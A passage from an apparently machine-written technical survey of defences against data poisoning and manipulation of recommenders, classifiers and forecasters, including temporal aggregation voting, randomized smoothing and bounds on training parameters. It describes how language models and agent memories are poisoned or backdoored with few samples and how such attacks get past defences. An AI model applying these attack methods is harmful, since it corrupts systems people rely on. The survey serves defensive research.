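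|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 | 0.200 | 0.519 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 | 0.172 | 0.335 |

After CASPER's deletions, the original LSTM kept only about three of its ten recommendations. BERT4Rec's lists changed as much after random deletions as after CASPER's, which suggests that almost any small change to the training data reorders them.

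FINEST reduces this instability by fine-tuning a trained model. It first records the model's ranking for every training history. In each round of fine-tuning, it randomly deletes, replaces or inserts about 1% of the interactions and penalises the model for departing from the recorded order. One part of the penalty preserves the order of the top 100 items, and another keeps the next 100 below them. The model also continues to train on next-item prediction.

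In a test on BERT4Rec, the penalty contributed more than the simulated changes. Similarity under CASPER's deletions was 0.476 with the full method, 0.435 without the simulated changes and 0.366 without the penalty. Fine-tuning also slightly increased the share of cases in which BERT4Rec's top ten contained the correct next song, from 31.8% to 34.3%.

FINEST is an empirical defence because its tests cover only a few of the possible changes, and it provides no upper limit on the damage from the rest. There are far more ways to choose 1,300 records from 1.3 million than anyone could test, and neither random sampling nor CASPER is certain to find the most damaging one. Stability may also be undesirable. Oh and colleagues note that a new user's recommendations should change when one of their few interactions changes. If the recorded rankings already reflect manipulation, preserving them would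 preserve the manipulation.

PORE would not easily certify these models against such changes because it counts altered users, and 1,300 deletions could affect all 980 users in the LastFM data. A certificate would need to count altered interactions and still leave each model enough data to learn the order in which people choose items.

### Altered histories at prediction time

Changing a user's history can also strongly affect a sequential recommender. In *Disagreement as Signals* (2026), researchers used a language model to choose a plausible related item for each user and inserted it into the history. This could sharply change a few of a transformer's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier item matters, and distort its predictions. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make such attacks, called profile pollution, harder to notice.

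Random tests can make a recommender look more robust than it is against attacks that use fake users or altered histories. *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes a test that randomly keeps, deletes or inserts items in the ratio 4:3:3. One model lost only 3% to 4% of its combined accuracy score on three datasets. This suggests that the model can tolerate accidental clicks and missing records, but an attacker would choose the most damaging items and positions.

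Smoothing by random deletion, which RS-Del applies to malware detection, could in principle certify a list of recommendations against an attacker's changes to a user's history. Suppose the defender deletes each item in the history with probability 0.9, asks the model for one recommendation, and repeats this many times. If an attacker replaces two items, both replacements are deleted with probability 0.81, so the share of runs that recommend any given item can fall by at most 19 percentage points. An item recommended in 30% of runs would therefore keep at least 11%. At most eight other items can also have 11% or more, so it stays in the top ten. With three replacements, its share could fall to 3%, which is too low to guarantee a place in the top ten.

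So much deletion could ruin accuracy, as it could with short windows of sensor readings. The few purchases that remain may still show a person's tastes, but most of the order and timing that sequential models rely on would be lost. No published work appears to have tested such a certificate on a sequential recommender. The closest earlier work that Jia and colleagues cite is a 2020 method that certifies factorization machines, which predict from combinations of features, against changes to discrete inputs.

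### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders give a language model the user's history as text, often with titles, ratings and reviews, and ask it for the next item. No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to protect these recommenders, or any others, against fake users or altered histories. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes most existing robustness work as largely empirical and lists provable guarantees as a direction for future research.

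*Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) proposes a defence that resembles smoothing but does not give a certificate. It creates several cleaned versions of a history and takes a vote among the resulting recommendations. For each version, it chooses at random how many items to clean, then deletes or replaces those that seem least likely given the rest of the history. An attacker can influence which items are cleaned by inserting items that fit well together, so that genuine purchases look out of place. The proof for smoothing by random deletion does not apply here, because it requires that the chance of removing an item not depend on what the item is.

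Hou, Wang and Kang (2026) use "proof" in another sense in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*. Their system, PROVE-REC, first turns a user's history into a few claims, such as that the user prefers comfortable headphones, and links each claim to particular purchases or reviews. It then recommends an item using only the claims and the linked records. The researchers test whether masking the evidence makes a claim less likely, and whether removing a claim weakens the recommendation.

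Hou and colleagues state that their "proof" is a structure people can check, not a formal derivation. They also give conditions under which the shortened history produces the same top recommendations as the full one. This result compares two versions of the same history, so it does not limit what an attacker could do by changing that history. If someone adds a false five-star review, the system could cite it as evidence for a false preference.

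The nearest recent certificate is for search. *RobustMask* (2025) randomly masks words to certify that no document ranked below a text-ranking model's top K results can enter the top K through a limited number of word substitutions. A similar certificate could help a shop whose sellers rewrite product descriptions to rank higher in a language-model recommender. It would cover only the descriptions, so the shop would need separate protection for the user's history.

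False information can also persist in the memory that recommenders acting as agents keep between interactions. Hu (2026) describes recent attacks that corrupt this memory or poison user profiles. A certificate for a single history would not cover these attacks if the false entry had already changed the agent's memory.

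## Training data poisoned for a limited time

PORE's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of fake users, and most other certificates against poisoning have a similar limit on altered records. Such a limit is hard to justify for a system that retrains on whatever the public submits, because an attacker who can post ten records can often post ten thousand.

Like PORE, other voting defences rely on each poisoned record influencing only some of the models, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. In deep partition aggregation, for example, the defender splits the records into separate groups and trains one model on each, so one poisoned record can change only one vote. With 3,000 models, 1,500 poisoned records in different groups could corrupt half of the votes, and no prediction would have a guarantee.

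Collecting more data doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed almost the same, so the share needed was about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest.

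In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi instead limit the time an attacker has to poison the data. Many records are dated, and an attacker who starts today cannot add anything to last year's data.

### Earliness and duration

The earliness of an attack is how long before the end of training it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. If a model's training data end on 30 June and an attacker posts false records throughout May, the earliness is two months and the duration is one month. Neither measure depends on how many records the attacker posts.

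Both measures assume that attackers cannot forge dates. Any change to an old record must also give it a new date, because otherwise an attacker could alter the data without the dates showing it.

A limit on earliness suits a platform that expects to discover any attack within a few months, while a limit on duration suits one that may have been attacked at some unknown time in the past, for example while someone controlled a stolen account.

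### Voting by models from different months

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each period on data from the last n periods. The latest k models vote on each prediction.

Suppose an ensemble has nine monthly models, each trained on three months of data, so k = 9 and n = 3. Seven models classify a headline as sport and two as politics. If an attack began two months ago, only the two newest models can have been trained on poisoned data, because the others finished training before it started. At worst, the attack switches both of their votes from sport to politics, which changes the result from 7–2 to 5–4. Sport still wins, so the prediction is certified for an earliness of two months. A third corrupted model could change the result to 4–5.

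Corrupting m models can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2m votes. An attack with an earliness of τ periods can corrupt at most τ models, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2τ votes. The proof holds for any number of poisoned records and makes no assumption about how the models learn.

Because the defender knows which models an attack could have reached, checking how each model voted can give a longer guarantee. If the two votes for politics came from the two newest models, an attack on those models cannot take any votes away from sport. An attack with an earliness of four months could reach only the four newest models, and the five oldest would still outvote them in favor of sport.

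Duration is more difficult because poisoned data stay in the training window after the attack ends. With a three-month window, an attack in March alone affects the models for March, April and May, and an attack in March and April affects the models from March to June. In general, if the window covers n periods and τ consecutive periods are poisoned, the attack affects τ + n − 1 models, from the one for the first poisoned period to the one trained n − 1 periods after the last poisoned period.

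In the 7–2 vote, an attack lasting one month could therefore corrupt three models and change the result, even though the lead is large enough to withstand an attack with an earliness of two months. Both results hold because an attack confined to the latest month affects only the newest model. The next two models that would be trained on the poisoned data do not exist yet.

The same argument applies to numerical forecasts if the defender takes the median of the models' outputs instead of a vote. If two of nine models are corrupted, the median stays between the third-lowest and third-highest of the original forecasts. *TimeGuard* (2026) tests a defence for poisoned forecasters but gives no such bound. The tests used a backdoor attack, which trains a forecaster to produce a chosen pattern whenever a trigger appears in its input. On the PEMS03 dataset, the defended forecasters' average distance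 from the attacker's pattern stayed above 35 at every poisoning rate tested.

### The news benchmark

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on a benchmark of 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, with 91,329 test items. The benchmark simulates a service that collects data continuously and periodically deploys an updated model. It averages about 2,700 headlines per month, so each model would have little data if n were small.

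Even when all the models agree, a vote can withstand corruption of fewer than half of them. The table gives the resulting upper limits for several settings with monthly models. Predictions have shorter guarantees whenever the models disagree.

| Voting models k | Months of data per model n | Headlines per model | Longest possible earliness | Longest possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2,700 | 5 months | 5 months |
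| 12 | 3 | 8,100 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 12 | 6 | 16,200 | 5 months | None |
| 24 | 1 | 2,700 | 11 months | 11 months |
| 24 | 6 | 16,200 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 12 | 32,400 | 11 months | None |

Even a year of training data is only about a sixth of the archive. If the news changes slowly, a longer training window usually makes each model more accurate, and it does not reduce the longest possible earliness. But each extra month shortens the longest possible duration by one month.

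### Old data and a changing world

Discarding old data eventually removes the effect of an attack, whereas a system that always retrains on its entire history keeps every poisoned record it fails to detect. If 12 models vote and each is trained on a three-month window of data, one month of poisoned data affects at most three votes at a time, and the last affected model leaves the vote after 14 monthly deployments.

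Protection against recent attacks comes from models trained before the poisoned data appeared, so these models also lack information about any recent change in the world. A prediction certified for an earliness of five months would be the same whatever the last five months of data contained, so true information from those months cannot change it either.

For example, until early 2020 a headline containing the word "corona" was probably about beer. If 12 monthly models had all learned this, seven of them would have to learn the new meaning before the majority vote changed. A single model retrained on the latest month might have adapted immediately, but an attacker could have misled it just as quickly. Giving newer models more weight would make the vote adapt faster but reduce the protection against poisoning.

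The loss of accuracy depends on how fast the relation between inputs and labels changes. As with any measure of test accuracy, results from past months may not predict results for the next month. A defender could use temporal aggregation for categories that rarely change and have people review new topics.

### Can the dates be trusted?

A record's author can often control the date printed on it, so the date the defender collected the content is a safer choice. If the defender trains each model when its period ends and then stores it unchanged, a backdated record that arrives later cannot affect that model. The risk returns if the defender rebuilds old models from an archive.

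When a dataset stores web links instead of content, someone who buys an expired domain can change what an old link returns. A record listed under 2019 may then contain material from this year. The defender can rely on the earlier date only if they kept a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the original.

Labels may also arrive later than the records they describe. A bank might not learn that a payment was fraudulent until two months later. If an attacker can alter labels for d periods after each record arrives, an attack lasting τ periods can affect up to τ + d + n − 1 models. With a two-month delay and three-month windows, one month of access could corrupt five models instead of three.

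An attack can bypass the dates in two other ways. If all the voting models start from the same pretrained network, poison in that network's training data can influence every vote. False records can also influence the genuine data that arrive after the attack has stopped, as with recommender systems.

### Patient attackers

The vote does not protect against an attacker who starts early and continues for long enough. Someone who posts one false record every month for a year has an attack duration of about 12 months, which exceeds every limit in the table. Partition voting would easily withstand this attack, since 12 records can change at most 12 of its 3,000 votes. Limits on time and limits on the number of records therefore protect against different attackers, and neither guarantee implies the other.

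The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning, but lists slow poisoning over many updates as a direction for research on attacks. Measuring such attacks by their duration can overstate the damage. If an attacker posts one record in January and one in December, the duration is 12 months, but with n = 1 only two models train on poisoned data. A certificate could instead limit the number of poisoned periods, p, wherever they fall, and allow for at most pn corrupted models.

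The voting guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time, so a collective certificate can cover more predictions than certifying each one separately. Suppose a three-month attack could change the predictions for half of a set of headlines only by corrupting the January to March models, and for the other half only by corrupting the April to June models. With n = 1, separate certification covers none of these predictions, although any single attack leaves at least half unchanged. The defender can calculate the collective guarantee by trying each possible starting month and counting the predictions the attack could not change. For earliness, the collective and separate counts are equal because the same models are exposed for every headline.

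### Bounds on the trained parameters

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single model without changing its architecture or adding a vote. The method starts from the model's initial parameters and, at each training step, calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached under an allowed attack. This resembles bounding a recurrent network's hidden state, except that the method bounds the parameters instead.

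If the attacker can replace records with anything, the trainer must cap each record's gradient, which determines how much that record changes the parameters. Suppose the cap is ±1, each batch has 10,000 records and 100 of them may be poisoned. The attack can then change the average gradient by at most 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.02, this moves a parameter by at most 0.0004 in one step. But the altered parameters also change the gradients of clean records at later steps, so the ranges of possible parameter values can widen by much more than 0.0004 per step.

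The limit applies to the number of poisoned records in each batch, so an attack can continue indefinitely if no batch exceeds it. Temporal aggregation instead allows an attacker to poison every record that arrives during a limited period.

One set of parameter ranges covers every later prediction, so it can limit the average error on a test set as well as individual errors. In one experiment, a classifier of retinal scans was trained to recognize a new disease, with 6,000 images per batch. Its guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original classifier's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch could be false.

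The bounds usually require large batches or fewer passes through the data than normal, and they are weaker for problems with many classes. Training with them typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. But on handwritten digits with false labels, the method never gave better guarantees than partition voting with 3,000 models.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), avoids the loose bounds of earlier interval methods by putting the attack, every training step and the test into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and the exact guarantee. The interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all the settings tested. But the experiments used linear models and only 80 to 320 training records. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it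 had found the worst attack only for up to five false labels.

Both methods fix the initial parameters and the order of the training records. A system that retrains on new data would need a new calculation for each training run.

### Models that learn without starting again

Some systems update an existing model with each new record instead of training a new one. The effect of a poisoned record can then remain in the parameters after the record is gone, and the attacker can observe each update before choosing the next record.

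*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies this kind of learning. At each step, the attacker supplies the next record with fixed probability ε, choosing it from a limited set after seeing the entire training history. The certificate bounds the average loss over an indefinitely long run, so it covers patient attackers.

To obtain the bound, the defender chooses a function λ of the model's parameters. At each step, the defender adds the current loss to the expected change in λ and finds the largest possible value of this sum for any parameters and any allowed record. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ largely cancel, so the average loss cannot exceed that value.

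For example, suppose a system estimates an average by moving its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards each new value. The true average is 0, and 1% of the values come from an attacker, who can send values no larger than 10. If the loss is θ and λ = θ/η, the sum reduces to the expected new value, which is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The attacker therefore cannot raise the long-run average of the estimate above 0.1. Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes, and leave other models to future work.

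They describe Wang and Feizi's attacker as poisoning a stored dataset all at once, without reacting to training. But the vote in temporal aggregation also withstands an attacker who watches earlier models, as long as the clean data stay the same, because the proof already assumes that every exposed model votes in the most damaging way.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn a series of tasks while a penalty keeps the parameters close to their previous values. They prove that if an attacker systematically shifts the data in a fixed share of tasks, even by a limited amount, no penalty can guarantee convergence to the best model in every case. With a plain running average, for instance, shifting one task in ten by 1 leaves a permanent error of 0.1. If the attacker adds only random noise that averages zero, convergence is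 possible when the noise is limited, but not when its permitted size grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

A system can defend against a finite number of attacks, even very large ones, if it can reject poisoned tasks. The size of an update is not enough to identify these tasks, because if a poisoned task moves a parameter from 0 to 5 and the next clean task moves it back, both updates are the same size. Hu and Duan therefore compare the latest two updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier tasks, and freeze the model when the result indicates an attack.
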